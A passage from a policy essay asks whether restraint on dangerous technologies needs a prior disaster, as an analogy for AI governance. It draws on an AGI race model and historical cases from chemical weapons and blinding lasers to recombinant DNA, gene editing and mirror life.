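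Disasters can also lead to the opposite of restraint. *The Impact of Mass Shootings on Gun Policy* (Luca, Malhotra and Poliquin, 2019) examines what American states did after mass shootings. Its data, as Poliquin describes them, cover all fifty states from 1990 to 2014 and include more than 20,000 gun bills and nearly 3,200 laws. As expected of a focusing event, a mass shooting led legislators to introduce 15 per cent more gun bills in that state over the following year, and the effect grew with media coverage.

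Mass shootings put gun policy on the agenda, but the party in power decided what to do about it. Luca and colleagues found that in states where Republicans controlled the legislature, the number of laws loosening gun restrictions doubled in the year after a mass shooting. They found no significant effect on laws that tightened restrictions, or on laws of any kind where Democrats were in control. Some people see a shooting as evidence that there are too many guns, and others as evidence that more citizens need guns to defend themselves.

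Sometimes a disaster turns people against a technology that didn't cause it. In the 1990s, people in Britain caught a fatal brain disease from cattle that had eaten feed made from other cattle. AI Impacts includes the outbreak among the events that fed European opposition to genetically modified food, although genetic modification had nothing to do with the disease. That opposition rose by double digits in many countries between 1996 and 1999 and led to a de facto moratorium in the European Union. People had presumably become less willing to trust assurances about food, but the cloning of Dolly the sheep became public in the same period, so it's hard to tell how much of the opposition came from either event.

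*Warning shots for AI existential risk*, a 2026 post on the online forum LessWrong, describes similar ways an AI disaster might fail to change AI policy. If terrorists used AI to design a virus, investigators might never learn that AI had been involved, and people would want more AI to help develop a vaccine. After an AI-assisted attack on a power grid, companies might buy AI systems to defend themselves. If a hostile state had launched the attack, the public would probably blame that state and not the technology. These scenarios are guesses, but they resemble what happened after the real disasters closely enough to take seriously.

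### Whether fear can slow a race

Even a disaster that everyone correctly blamed on AI might not slow developers who were racing one another. Tan (2026) argues this in *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk*, using a mathematical model. Two players compete to deploy artificial general intelligence, meaning AI that can do any intellectual task a human can. The first to deploy takes nearly the whole prize if the system is safe, but if it is unsafe, the resulting catastrophe harms both players equally.

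Suppose the prize is worth 100, deployment costs 10, and the system has an 80 per cent chance of being safe. Suppose also that a catastrophe would cost each player 500. The leader's expected payoff is 0.8 × 100 − 0.2 × 500 − 10, which is −30. The follower wins nothing and bears the same risk, so its payoff is −0.2 × 500, or −100. Deploying is a bad bet, but letting the rival deploy is worse. The next table shows what happens when the cost of a catastrophe changes:

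| Cost of catastrophe to each player | Leader's payoff | Follower's payoff | Advantage of leading |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 70 | 0 | 70 |
| 500 | −30 | −100 | 70 |
| 5,000 | −930 | −1,000 | 70 |

A worse catastrophe doesn't change the advantage of leading, because the expected loss from catastrophe appears in both payoffs and cancels out when one is subtracted from the other. Tan calls this the cancellation effect. With these numbers, a player prefers leading to following whenever the prize is worth more than 12.5. But if a catastrophe causes a loss of 500, deployment has a positive expected payoff only when the prize is worth more than 137.5. Tan calls the range between these two values the "suicide region", and it grows as the catastrophe gets worse.

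A warning shot that convinced both players that a catastrophe would be ten times as bad as they had thought would therefore leave the race unchanged. It could even speed the race up if each player thought its own system was the safer one. If a player believes its system has an 80 per cent chance of being safe and its rival's has a 70 per cent chance, the advantage of leading rises from 120 to 570 when the loss from a catastrophe rises from 500 to 5,000.

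The algebra is right, but the conclusion depends heavily on the model having no outcome in which both players hold back. The follower's payoff assumes that the rival deploys. Suppose instead that if one player waits, there is some chance that the other will wait too, and that both then get zero. If the loss from a catastrophe is 500, waiting beats deploying only when the chance that the rival will also wait is above 70 per cent. If the loss is 5,000, the chance need only be above 7 per cent. A warning shot that raised the players' estimate of the loss from the first figure to the second would therefore make them much more willing to wait.

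A model by Abraham, Kavner and Moon at RAND, which Tan discusses, reaches a similar result. In it, both players can stably hold back if the expected harm from a disaster outweighs the advantage of being first. Tan replies that the model describes the choice before a race begins, and that once the race is under way each side assumes the other is accelerating. Mathematics can't settle this disagreement because it depends on what governments and companies believe about their rivals. A public disaster might change those beliefs, since each side would know that the other had seen it too.

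Tan also treats a warning shot as news about how bad a catastrophe would be, but a real disaster would probably make people think a catastrophe was more likely too. In Tan's model, this weakens the race. If the chance of a safe system falls from 80 to 50 per cent, the advantage of leading drops from 70 to 40, and below 10 per cent following is better than leading. So only a drastic loss of confidence in the technology could stop the race by itself, but a smaller one could still make other measures more effective.

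The winner-takes-all assumption matters just as much. If the follower could expect 40 per cent of the prize, the advantage of leading in the original example would fall from 70 to 6. For this reason, Tan proposes agreements to share the prize, along with a financial penalty only for whoever deploys an unsafe system. In the same example, a penalty above 350 for a failed deployment would make following the better choice. Tan accepts that a warning shot could work if it led governments to adopt such measures. The model is therefore less pessimistic than its headline result. In both the model and the history, fear helps only if it leads to a rule that changes what competitors stand to gain or lose.

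A disaster is not enough to produce restraint. People who hope that a warning shot will create a norm against dangerous AI are relying on advocates, institutions and proposals that may not be ready when it comes. But the pessimistic argument needs premise 3 to show that governments rarely restrain a technology *without* a disaster. The ozone treaty counts against that, because the ozone hole alarmed people before it had visibly hurt anyone.

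## Weapons that were restricted, or not, before any disaster

Weapons are a harder test of early restraint than CFCs, because a government that gives one up may be weaker in its next war. Governments have nevertheless agreed to restrict several weapons that had hurt few people or none, and have failed to restrict others despite years of warnings:

| Weapon or place, and date of rule | Harm already seen | Harm people feared | Who pushed for a rule | Cost of restraint | Did the rule hold? |
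|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gas shells, 1899 | None | Mass poisoning, especially of civilians | Russia | Seemed small | No, but states renewed it |
| Bombs from balloons, 1899 | Almost none | Inaccurate bombing of towns | Russia | Small until aircraft improved | No, it lapsed |
| Antarctica, 1959 | A few warning shots | Military bases and nuclear tests | United States, scientists | Small | Yes |
| Nuclear weapons in orbit, 1967 | Satellites damaged by a test | Bombs permanently overhead | UN, both superpowers | Small | So far |
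| Biological weapons, 1972 | Japanese attacks in China | Man-made epidemics | Scientists, Britain, United States | Small for some states | The Soviet Union broke it secretly |
| Environmental modification, 1977 | Rainmaking in the Vietnam War | Artificial floods and earthquakes | American senators, Soviet Union | Small | Apparently |
| Blinding lasers, 1995 | Almost none | Soldiers blinded in large numbers | Sweden, Switzerland, Red Cross | Small | Largely |
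| Cyber weapons, no binding ban | Blackouts, financial losses | Collapse of power and banking | Officials, security experts | Large | Voluntary rules, often ignored |
| Autonomous weapons, no rule yet | Reports of battlefield use | Machines killing without human judgment | Campaigners, Red Cross, many smaller states | Large for leading armies | Not applicable |

### Gas, before and after 1915

Russia convened the Hague peace conference of 1899 because, as a largely agrarian country, it feared what industry would do to armaments, according to the EU Non-Proliferation and Disarmament Consortium's *Evolution of the norm against chemical weapons*. The conference outlawed projectiles designed to spread asphyxiating gas, which nobody had yet developed. Price and Tannenwald argue in *Norms and Deterrence* that the delegates accepted the ban largely because they did not think it mattered. It applied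 only in wars between signatories, and it lapsed if any other state joined. Alfred Mahan, an American delegate, remarked that people had always called new weapons barbarous and adopted them anyway. Watts (2015) uses the remark to open *Regulation-Tolerant Weapons, Regulation-Resistant Weapons and the Law of War*, a study of why some attempts to restrict weapons succeed.

The declaration failed to restrain armies that wanted to use gas. In April 1915 German troops released chlorine from cylinders at Ypres, in Belgium. This attack arguably fell outside the ban, which covered only projectiles, but both sides were soon firing gas shells too. Gas had killed roughly 90,000 soldiers by the end of the war.

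But the failed rule may have shaped how people reacted to gas. Price (2013) argues in *The World's Red Line* that because gas was already illegal, any use of it caused controversy, even against soldiers. People objected to bombs and shells only when armies used them against civilians or the wounded. After the war, the chemical industry and the armies' gas departments, especially in the United States and Britain, exaggerated the danger of future gas attacks, hoping to win tariffs and budgets. Opponents of gas repeated these forecasts, and the alarm led to new demands for a ban.

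At the Washington naval conference of 1921–22, a committee of experts advised treating gas like high explosive and banning only its use against cities and other large groups of civilians. Charles Evans Hughes, the US secretary of state, proposed banning it altogether. According to Price and Tannenwald, the delegates agreed because they thought they were restating an old rule that would not stop anyone from preparing for gas warfare. The Washington treaty never took effect, but its clause on gas became the basis of the Geneva Protocol of 1925, which banned the use of gas in war.

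A defender of premise 3 can fairly reply that the Geneva Protocol followed the largest chemical war ever fought. Price answers that the war left no agreed memory of gas as uniquely horrible. In 1926 the American Legion, a veterans' organisation, called gas one of the most humane weapons of the war, and the soldiers in Erich Maria Remarque's novel *All Quiet on the Western Front* find tanks more horrifying. Few civilians had encountered gas, but they feared gas raids on cities, which had not happened. Price thinks this fear lasted because gas, unlike ordinary bombing, never became familiar. This usefully corrects premise 2, but it's hard to believe that people would have feared gas so much in 1925 if no soldier had choked on it in 1915. The norm probably owed something to both the early rule and the later disaster.

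The norm against chemical weapons has since survived several violations. Iraq used gas in its war with Iran in the 1980s but did not admit it until the last year of the war, when its leaders said they still supported the general rule. After a large gas attack in Syria in 2013, both sides denied responsibility, which Price took as a sign that the attack was reinforcing the norm. Non-use has also helped the norm, whatever the reasons for it. Hitler did not use gas in battle, mainly because he feared retaliation, but speakers in American Senate debates about Iraq argued that gas must be especially bad if even Hitler had not used it.

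The norm came under strain in 1945, when George Marshall, the US army's chief of staff, proposed using gas against the Japanese. Dolan (2013) argues from this case in *Unthinkable and Tragic* that a taboo can stop constraining individuals when it conflicts with another norm they take seriously. Similarly, in the nuclear surveys, support for a strike rose with the number of American soldiers it would save.

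### Germs and lasers

Biological weapons had killed people before governments banned them, but the deaths were not widely known. In the 1930s and 1940s Japanese army scientists spread plague and other diseases in China, killing thousands of people, perhaps many more. The United States gave the leading scientists immunity from prosecution in return for their data. When the Soviet Union put others on trial in 1949, Western governments dismissed the trial as propaganda. The scientists who campaigned against germ weapons in the 1960s talked mostly about epidemics that might happen.

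President Nixon renounced biological weapons in November 1969. His advisers thought they added little to the security of a country with nuclear weapons, and worried that poorer states could copy them cheaply. The Biological Weapons Convention of 1972 banned developing, producing and stockpiling them, whereas the Geneva Protocol had banned only their use. But the convention created no agency to carry out inspections, as Klyman and Piliero (2024) note in *AI and the A-bomb*.

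The Soviet Union helped to write the Biological Weapons Convention and then secretly expanded its own programme, which came to employ tens of thousands of people. In 1979 anthrax leaked from a military plant in Sverdlovsk and killed more than sixty people. Soviet officials blamed contaminated meat, and Moscow did not accept that the military was responsible until 1992.

The campaign against blinding lasers had even less past harm to cite when it started. Sweden and Switzerland proposed a ban at a Red Cross conference in 1986, when many governments regarded such weapons as science fiction. The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) published a pamphlet comparing lasers to the gas that had blinded soldiers in 1918. Campaigners also stressed that doctors could not treat the injury and that no state still used blinding as a punishment, though many still executed people.

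In early 1995, manufacturers advertised two kinds of blinding laser weapon for sale. This advertising, rather than any casualty, helped convince officials that the danger was real. The US Defense Department dropped its opposition to a ban and cancelled its own research, and governments adopted a protocol that October. By July 2024, 110 states had joined it, according to The Practical Guide to Humanitarian Law. This is the clearest exception to premise 3 among the weapons bans, although campaigners did invoke the memory of an earlier disaster.

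### Antarctica, space and the weather

Some Cold War treaties kept weapons out of places that had hardly any. By the 1950s seven states claimed parts of Antarctica, and in 1952 Argentine troops fired over the heads of a British party landing at Hope Bay. Twelve states signed the Antarctic Treaty in 1959, after their scientists had worked there together. It bans military bases, weapons tests and nuclear explosions, and lets the main parties inspect one another's stations at any time. The treaty has held, but few governments had a strong military reason to be in Antarctica.

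In 1962 an American nuclear test about 400 kilometres above the Pacific put out street lights in Hawaii and damaged several satellites. The Outer Space Treaty of 1967 bans nuclear weapons in orbit and military bases on the Moon. Klyman and Piliero recommend the treaty as a model for AI because it limits what states do with a capability without stopping them from developing it, and because it makes each state responsible for what its companies do.

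The superpowers gave up little, since they already had missiles that travelled through space and were easier to aim than a bomb in orbit. The Soviet Union later deployed a missile that could enter orbit and come down before completing a circuit, which arguably complied with the treaty's wording. In 2024 the United States accused Russia of developing a nuclear weapon to destroy satellites, and Russia denied it.

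The 1977 convention on environmental modification is a borderline case, because it followed actual use in war. From 1967 to 1972 American aircraft seeded clouds over Southeast Asia to lengthen the rainy season and wash out North Vietnamese supply routes. Journalists exposed the programme, US Senator Claiborne Pell campaigned for a ban, and the two superpowers negotiated one. The convention forbids the hostile use of environmental modification techniques with "widespread, long-lasting or severe" effects.

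Nobody could say how much extra rain the secret programme had produced, and no particular flood became a symbol of the practice. Nobody was able to cause many of the dangers people discussed, such as artificial earthquakes. So a secret programme of doubtful effect was enough to lead to a treaty, at least when neither superpower expected much from the technology.

### Whether governments give up only what they do not want

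In nearly all these cases, governments gave up something they thought they could do without. In 1928 M. W. Royse, who studied the regulation of aerial bombing, held as a general rule that the better a weapon works, the less likely the rules of war are to limit it (quoted in Price's *A genealogy of the chemical weapons taboo*, 1995). If Royse was right, we can infer little about AI from the early bans, because governments and companies value AI highly.

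The ban on bombing from balloons supports him. States agreed to a five-year ban in 1899, when balloons were too inaccurate to be much use. By the second Hague conference, in 1907, France, Germany and Italy had made progress in aviation and opposed renewing it. All the main powers in the First World War bombed cities.

Blinding lasers fit as well. The protocol covers only lasers specifically designed to cause permanent blindness, so armies kept the ones they used for aiming and measuring distance. The United States gave up biological weapons because it thought it could manage without them, while the Soviet Union evidently wanted them and cheated on the convention that banned them. The convention didn't prevent the Soviet arsenal, but it made it less useful, because a government can't deter anyone with weapons it denies having.

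A weapon's low military value explains why a government might accept a ban, but not why anyone proposes one. Armies own many mediocre weapons that no treaty covers, and blinding lasers would probably have gone into service if Sweden, Switzerland and the ICRC had not campaigned against them for nine years. Watts lists effectiveness as only one of several qualities, including novelty and notoriety, that make a weapon easy or hard to regulate.

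A government may also want to ban a weapon because it expects the weapon to work and its rivals to gain more from it. Britain refused to ratify the balloon ban of 1899, but in 1907 it supported extending it because it had begun to fear that air power would threaten its navy. Nixon's advisers similarly worried about poorer states having germ weapons.

The best reply to Royse is that people can get used to restraint before it requires them to give up a military advantage. The delegates of 1899 badly misjudged gas, and Price and Tannenwald note that military establishments have often rated it highly since. During the Second World War an American general called it the most promising weapon against Japanese soldiers in caves, and Japan could not have retaliated in kind. But President Roosevelt strongly opposed this, and the United States never used gas in the Pacific islands, even though it did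 not join the Geneva Protocol until 1975. His opposition and a lack of preparation both mattered, so the norm doesn't fully explain this restraint. Price and Tannenwald argue, however, that armies were unprepared partly because the norm had kept gas from becoming a standard weapon.

Royse's rule is therefore a good guide to which restrictions governments will agree to, but is less reliable on whether they will keep to them later. It also suggests that an early ban has its best chance while nobody knows how valuable a technology is, and that time may already have passed for advanced AI.

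### Whether the public rejects weapons without famous victims

A ban on a valuable weapon might last longer if voters would punish a government for breaking it. But if people reject only weapons whose victims they have heard of, they will not defend a ban that came before any disaster. In a relevant experiment, reported in *Too brutal for war*, Allison, Herzog and Sukin (2026) asked 1,046 American adults in January 2023 to imagine Japan in a conflict with China and Russia over resources in the East China Sea. Each person judged ten pairs of possible American strikes on a munitions factory.

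The researchers randomly varied the country, the weapon, the chance of success and whether the strike would kill "some", "many" or "a massive amount of" people. This design, called a conjoint experiment, makes it possible to estimate how much one feature matters when the others stay the same. The table gives the effect of each change on approval, which people rated from 1 to 5:

| Change to the strike | Effect on approval |
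|---|---|
| Conventional to cyber | +0.06 |
| Conventional to cluster munitions | −0.24 |
| Conventional to chemical | −0.73 |
| Conventional to biological | −0.76 |
| Conventional to nuclear | −0.91 |
| "Some" deaths to "many" | −0.33 |
| "Some" deaths to "a massive amount" | −0.57 |
| Chance of success from 65% to 95% | +0.18 |

Respondents disliked biological weapons nearly as much as nuclear ones, though few could have named a victim of germ warfare, unless they remembered the anthrax letters that killed five Americans in 2001. Allison and colleagues describe casualties as the main influence on respondents' choices, and more respondents called casualties very important than said so of the type of weapon. But in these estimates, changing a conventional strike to a biological one lowered approval more than raising the deaths from "some" to "a massive amount".

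Fear of retaliation does not explain the ranking well. About 87 per cent of respondents expected China to respond to a conventional strike with a significant counterattack, and about 88 per cent expected one after a chemical strike. However, the researchers did not ask how severe respondents thought the counterattack would be, and their answers could have differed a great deal between weapons.

If Hiroshima explains the whole gap between nuclear and biological weapons, it accounts for only 0.15 of the 0.91 points. This calculation is crude because Hiroshima may also have affected how people see biological weapons. Diplomats have grouped nuclear, chemical and biological weapons as weapons of mass destruction since 1948, and some of the horror of one may have spread to the others. Respondents had also recently lived through a pandemic, and they read a short description of each weapon before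 they chose.

Cyber weapons have no famous victims either, and respondents approved of them about as much as conventional ones. People seem to need some idea of what a weapon does to a human body before they object to it, whether or not they remember it being used. Everyone has been ill and knows that disease spreads, but most people have experienced a cyberattack only as a lost password. The survey did not cover autonomous weapons, which Allison and colleagues leave to future research.

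### What a bright line adds

People can enforce a norm only if they can agree on when someone has broken it. Hughes's total ban on gas made violations easier to identify than the experts' proposal in Washington did. Under the experts' version, a government could have used gas near a town and argued that it was aiming at soldiers, as governments have often argued about bombs. Firing even one gas shell would violate a total ban. Schelling made the same argument for a rule against all nuclear weapons, including small ones.

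A rule against using a weapon may be much clearer than a rule against having it. The biological and chemical conventions both rest on the "general purpose criterion", which experts worked out at the League of Nations between the wars, according to the disarmament website The Trench. It prohibits toxic chemicals and germs unless the holder has a permitted purpose, such as medicine. This covers agents that nobody has invented yet, but a tank of bacteria looks much the same whether its owner is making vaccines or weapons. The 1993 Chemical Weapons Convention gave an international organisation intrusive inspection powers, and the Hoover Institution argues that such monitoring reinforced the taboo. The biological convention had no inspectors, so the Soviet Union could hide its biological programme for years.

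Cyber weapons lack even a clear line between use and non-use. Spies and saboteurs break into a computer system in much the same way, and the victim may not be able to tell them apart until the damage starts. Officials have warned since the 1990s of an electronic or "cyber" Pearl Harbor, a surprise attack that would cripple a country, but actual attacks have mostly cost money, as WannaCry did. In December 2015 the UN General Assembly endorsed voluntary norms, including one against damaging another country's critical infrastructure. That same month, hackers whom Western governments link to Russian military intelligence cut the power to more than 230,000 people in Ukraine.

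Klyman and Piliero find some encouragement in another agreement from 2015, in which Barack Obama and Xi Jinping pledged that their governments would not steal intellectual property by hacking. The pledge was fairly clear about what it covered, but by 2018 American officials were accusing China of breaking it. Decades of vivid warnings have not produced a firm norm against hacking, perhaps because the warnings were exaggerated, but also because intelligence agencies find hacking extremely useful.

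Autonomous weapons identify, select and attack targets without human intervention. This definition is hard to apply. A commander might have only seconds to approve each target a machine has chosen, and warships have for decades carried guns that can fire automatically at incoming missiles. The Hoover Institution names ambiguity of definition as one of the main obstacles to regulating military AI, and contrasts military AI with expanding bullets. Anyone can examine a bullet, but an inspector would need the software and a record of how the crew used it to find out whether a person really chose a target.

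Governments have discussed autonomous weapons for 13 years under the same convention that produced the laser ban. In August 2026 the UN secretary-general and the president of the ICRC warned that a race towards greater autonomy had already begun (PBS, *UN and Red Cross step up call for international rules*). The following month Human Rights Watch's *UN talks on killer robots ends with calls for negotiations growing* (2026) reported that a record number of states favoured negotiating binding rules and that accounts of such weapons on the battlefield were increasing.

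On 21 November the convention's 128 parties agreed that experts would draw up an international instrument in 2027 and 2028. The text uses the word "elaborate" because some governments objected to "negotiate", according to The New Indian Express' *Countries open path towards 'killer robots' pact* (2026). The parties have not decided whether the result will be binding. Campaigners count 98 states that support a binding agreement or are open to negotiating one, according to Jurist's *UN arms conference falls short of treaty mandate on autonomous weapons* (2026). But the convention works by consensus, and the United States prefers voluntary norms while Russia maintains that existing law is enough.

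The ninety-eight states open to a treaty make up about half the UN's members, well above the third at which Finnemore and Sikkink expect a norm to tip. But being open to a treaty is weaker than accepting a norm, and several of the states best able to build autonomous weapons are holding out. The land-mine campaign dealt with the same difficulty by negotiating outside this convention, without the great powers. A treaty on autonomous weapons made that way would leave out the most important armies, but it might still oblige them to justify their use of the weapons, as the United States had to justify its mines in Korea.

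The ICRC campaigned against both blinding lasers and autonomous weapons, and in both cases opponents said the dangers were speculative. Neither weapon had caused a famous disaster when its campaign began, so the absence of a disaster cannot explain why governments banned only lasers. Armies expected little from blinding lasers but expect a great deal from autonomous weapons, which are also harder to define. Premise 3 therefore holds best for weapons that governments value, and even for those a disaster may not be enough. After the First World War, many governments promised not to use gas, but the great powers kept stockpiling it for decades.

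## Research that scientists or the public held back without a disaster

Biologists have held back research several times since the 1970s, mostly before it had hurt anyone. They did so even though stopping civilian research can deprive patients of a treatment and scientists of the work they trained for, whereas a government that gives up a weapon loses some military power. The people who had to stop were researchers and companies rather than armies, and in that respect these cases resemble AI more than the weapons treaties do.

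### Recombinant DNA

In 1971 Paul Berg, a biochemist at Stanford, planned to put DNA from a monkey virus that causes tumours in rodents into a bacterium that lives in the human gut. The biologist Robert Pollack telephoned him to ask what would happen if the bacteria escaped. Berg could not rule out that they would spread cancer, so he postponed the experiment. Two years later Stanley Cohen and Herbert Boyer found a much easier way to join DNA from different species and copy it in bacteria, so many laboratories could now make such "recombinant" DNA.

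In July 1974 Berg and ten colleagues, including Cohen and Boyer, published a letter asking scientists everywhere to put off two types of experiment. One would give bacteria new toxins or new resistance to antibiotics, and the other would combine bacterial DNA with DNA from animal viruses. The letter had no legal force, but nobody has identified a scientist who ignored it.

In February 1975 about 140 people, most of them molecular biologists, met at Asilomar, a conference centre in California. They agreed to replace the moratorium with precautions that were stricter for experiments that seemed riskier, ranging from ordinary laboratory hygiene to sealed rooms and bacteria too weak to survive outside the laboratory. They ruled out a few experiments altogether. The US National Institutes of Health (NIH) turned the agreement into detailed guidelines in June 1976, and it could enforce them because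 it paid for much of the research. Companies did not have to follow the guidelines, though most said they would.

The moratorium lasted seven months. The feared harms did not appear, and NIH relaxed the guidelines in 1979 and several times in the early 1980s, until most experiments needed little special approval.

The biologists at Asilomar agreed to a short delay while they worked out how to continue safely, which is narrower evidence of scientists' ability to restrain themselves than people often take it to be. They also had selfish reasons to agree, because Congress might otherwise have written the rules, and lawyers at the meeting warned them that they could be liable for accidents. The organisers left biological weapons and the genetic modification of people off the agenda.

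The norm on recombinant DNA research also worked differently from the nuclear taboo, under which each year without nuclear use makes later use harder to justify. Harmless experiments with recombinant DNA were evidence about the danger, so it was sensible to loosen the rules as they accumulated. A norm of "not until we know it is safe" may therefore not last long.

### Human cloning

Scottish scientists announced in February 1997 that they had cloned a sheep, Dolly, from an adult sheep's cell. She was the only live lamb from 277 attempts. Within days President Clinton barred federal money for cloning people and asked private laboratories to hold back too. The Council of Europe opened a treaty against human cloning for signature in January 1998, Britain made it a crime in 2001, and many other countries passed similar laws.

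Nearly everyone in Congress opposed creating cloned babies, but the United States never passed a federal ban because some members also wanted to ban cloning embryos for medical research and others refused. Because of the same dispute, the UN adopted a non-binding declaration in 2005 instead of a proposed treaty. In much of the United States the norm has therefore been stronger than the law. In December 2002 a company linked to a religious sect announced the birth of a cloned girl but offered no evidence. Nearly thirty years after Dolly, nobody has shown that a cloned person exists.

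The norm against cloning humans has lasted a long time, but it has not been severely tested. Cloned animals often died young or had serious defects, so people could see what might happen to a cloned child before any child suffered. Primates were also difficult to clone, and Chinese scientists first cloned monkeys by the method used for Dolly the sheep only in 2018. Above all, few people want a cloned child.

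### Heritable gene editing

More people would want a child free of an inherited disease. Heritable editing changes an embryo's DNA in a way the resulting person can pass on. It became a practical possibility after 2012, when scientists showed how to use CRISPR, a tool that cuts DNA at a chosen place.

In March 2015 two groups of scientists published appeals not to use gene editing to make babies. Paul Berg and David Baltimore, who had both helped organise the 1975 Asilomar conference on recombinant DNA, signed one of them. That December the organisers of an international summit in Washington said it would be irresponsible to go ahead until the technique was safe and society broadly agreed. But in 2017 a committee of the US National Academies concluded that clinical trials might one day be acceptable under strict conditions. The Chinese scientist He Jiankui later cited that committee's criteria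 to justify his work creating gene-edited babies.

He Jiankui announced in November 2018 that he had edited the genomes of twin girls. Foong (2025), in *Call for a 10-Year Moratorium on Heritable Human Genome Editing*, explains that he meant to make them resistant to HIV. Scientists almost everywhere condemned the experiment, and no journal published his paper. BioNews' *From nuclear bombs to nuclear genomes* links the episode to new calls for an international moratorium. A Chinese court sentenced him to three years in prison, and China has since made implanting an edited embryo a specific crime.

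Finnemore and Sikkink would look for the justifications prompted by the norm against creating gene-edited babies. By that standard the norm was strong, since hardly anyone defended He Jiankui for violating it. But it failed to stop him. Several American scientists knew something of his plans beforehand, and none of them prevented him from going ahead.

The punishment did not end the dispute over heritable human genome editing either. In 2025 the International Society for Cell and Gene Therapy (ISCT), the American Society of Gene and Cell Therapy and the Alliance for Regenerative Medicine called for a ten-year moratorium on it. They repeated the call that November, in ISCT's *Global Scientific Consortium Reaffirms Position on Human Heritable Genome Editing* (2025), after news of companies that wanted to make the practice normal. *Start-ups reignite debate over CRISPR embryo editing* (Palmgren,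 2025) describes two of these companies, Manhattan Genomics and Preventive, neither of which had disclosed the diseases it hoped to prevent. A third, Bootstrap Bio, may have been planning trials in Honduras, where it could perhaps avoid American rules, according to a Bloomberg report cited in the Center for Genetics and Society's *The tech billionaires and rogue scientists moving to commercialize CRISPR babies*. Undark (2026) reported that Manhattan Genomics closed in March 2026, but its journalists still saw the commercial push accelerating.

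The case for restraint in editing human embryos has become more conditional as the science has improved. In June 2026 the biologist Paul Knoepfler discussed a Columbia University laboratory's new work on human embryos using base editing, which changes single letters of DNA. He called the work exciting and asked for a temporary moratorium (*New human embryo editing advances require tough conversations on ethical boundaries*, 2026). Smith and Hunt (2026), in *Society is not ready to bet on embryo editing*, oppose any use for at least ten years because patients do not need it, nobody has shown it to be safe, and the ethical questions remain open. One of their safety concerns is mosaicism, in which an edit reaches only some of the embryo's cells.

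Better editing could remove the worry about mosaicism, and a persuasive company might find patients who do need the treatment. The ethical objections to heritable editing would remain, but much of the current agreement among scientists is based on safety. People who object on principle may therefore lose allies once the technique works.

### Mirror life

DNA and proteins can exist in two forms that mirror each other, like left and right hands, and all known life uses the same form of each. A mirror bacterium would use the opposite form of both. Nobody has made one, but Glickstein thinks scientists might be able to in ten to thirty years (*A Policymaker's Guide to Mirror Life*, 2026).

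Until recently, building mirror cells was a respectable ambition. Ireland (2026) reports in *Danger in the mirror* that the US National Science Foundation awarded $4 million in 2019 to a team that wanted to design and build them, and that Chinese and European public funders supported related work. Kate Adamala, a biologist at the University of Minnesota who was working towards such cells, told The New York Times (2024) that making one would have created "a second tree of life".

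The alarm began with Open Philanthropy, a foundation that funds research on catastrophic risks. Ornes reports in *No one’s sure if synthetic mirror life will kill us all* that someone in its biosecurity group suggested looking into mirror life, and that in 2019 it began funding Kevin Esvelt of MIT to study this and other dangers. The foundation later brought Adamala and other builders of mirror cells together with immunologists, ecologists and plant biologists. The group spent weeks searching the scientific literature for a reason to dismiss the danger and found none that satisfied them.

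Immune systems recognise germs largely by the shapes of their molecules. A mirror bacterium's molecules would have mirror-image shapes, so the immune system might not detect the infection until it was fatal. Most antibiotics would probably fail for the same reason. Outside the body, the viruses that normally kill bacteria could not infect a mirror bacterium, and amoebae might not be able to digest it. It could still feed on simple nutrients that have no left- or right-handed form.

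In December 2024 Adamala, Agashe and thirty-six other scientists recommended in *Confronting the unprecedented risks of mirror life* that nobody be allowed to try to create mirror bacteria and that funders refuse to pay for it. They also wanted to stop anyone from making a complete mirror genome, an earlier step, but to allow research on individual mirror molecules because it may lead to longer-lasting drugs. Adamala and her colleagues gave up their own work on mirror cells.

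Some of the science remains uncertain. Ireland notes that the sugars on cell surfaces, which help immune systems distinguish the body's own cells from invaders, vary in handedness between species, so the immune system may detect mirror cells better than the warning suggests. Participants at a Geneva panel also discussed who funded the warnings, according to GESDA's *Science Diplomacy Week 2026 Day 1* (2026), which contrasts the public bodies that funded the early research with the philanthropies behind the recent warnings, many of them concerned with human extinction. A foundation that looks for catastrophic risks will tend to find them. But that doesn't explain why people who had built careers around mirror cells agreed with the warning, and their agreement is better evidence about the risk than the source of the funding.

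Institutions have responded unevenly. Nearly 100 researchers, funders and policymakers signed a statement against creating mirror life after a meeting at Asilomar in February 2025, and some signatories wrote in Think Global Health that, by their assessment, all research aimed at mirror bacteria had stopped. Several American funders said they would not support it. A UNESCO committee recommended a global moratorium, while Britain's main research funder only added mirror biology to its guidance on research that people could misuse. By February 2026 no major scientific body had declared a moratorium, which disappointed Paul-Enguerrand Fady, a British biosecurity expert who considered it a simple request.

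The United States Government (2026) set the firmest rule so far on 20 July 2026, when it prohibited federal funding for research that makes biological agents more dangerous and noted in a footnote that this includes creating mirror organisms. Scientists and institutions that break the policy can lose federal money for life sciences for up to five years. Huxiu's *美国高风险病原体研究新规为何引发争议* (2026) observed in September that no government had yet banned such research by law.

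If the warning is right, mirror life would be a catastrophe that nobody could learn from. Kalra, Crawford and colleagues (2026), in *A U.S. Strategy to Prevent the Creation of Mirror Life*, conclude that governments must act before the first mirror organism exists, because containment might become impossible as soon as one is created. Pessimists about AI describe the same problem. The country that had recently funded mirror-life research banned funding for it less than two years after the public warning. But nobody has yet had the chance to break the norm, and scientists expected a mirror bacterium to offer few benefits that they could not get in other ways.

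### Borrowed disasters

The American ban is part of a wider policy on dangerous experiments with germs and did not come from the mirror-life warning alone. Huxiu explains that worry about such experiments had grown after COVID-19, which some people believe came from a laboratory. That worry helped opponents of mirror bacteria, even though the bacteria had nothing to do with the pandemic.

The best-known case is Europe's resistance to genetically modified crops after the outbreak of bovine spongiform encephalopathy (BSE) in British cattle. British ministers had said for years that beef was safe, then admitted in March 1996 that it had probably infected some people. The first large shipments of modified soya reached Europe from America that autumn. The European Union (EU) approved no new modified crops after October 1998, and in June 1999 five governments said they would block approvals until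 there were stricter rules on labelling and tracing. Supermarkets dropped modified ingredients from their own brands. The moratorium ended in 2004, after the EU adopted such rules. Since 2015, however, member states have been able to ban cultivation on their own territory, and more than half have done so for all or part of it.

The memory of mad cow disease does not by itself explain which countries opposed genetically modified crops. Britain had by far the most cases of the disease, yet its government was not among the five. In 1997, four years before Austria found its first infected cow, more than 1.2 million Austrians signed a petition against genetic engineering in food and farming. Austrians could read about the British cases, but they also had an established environmental movement and many small farmers who saw nothing to gain from the new seeds.

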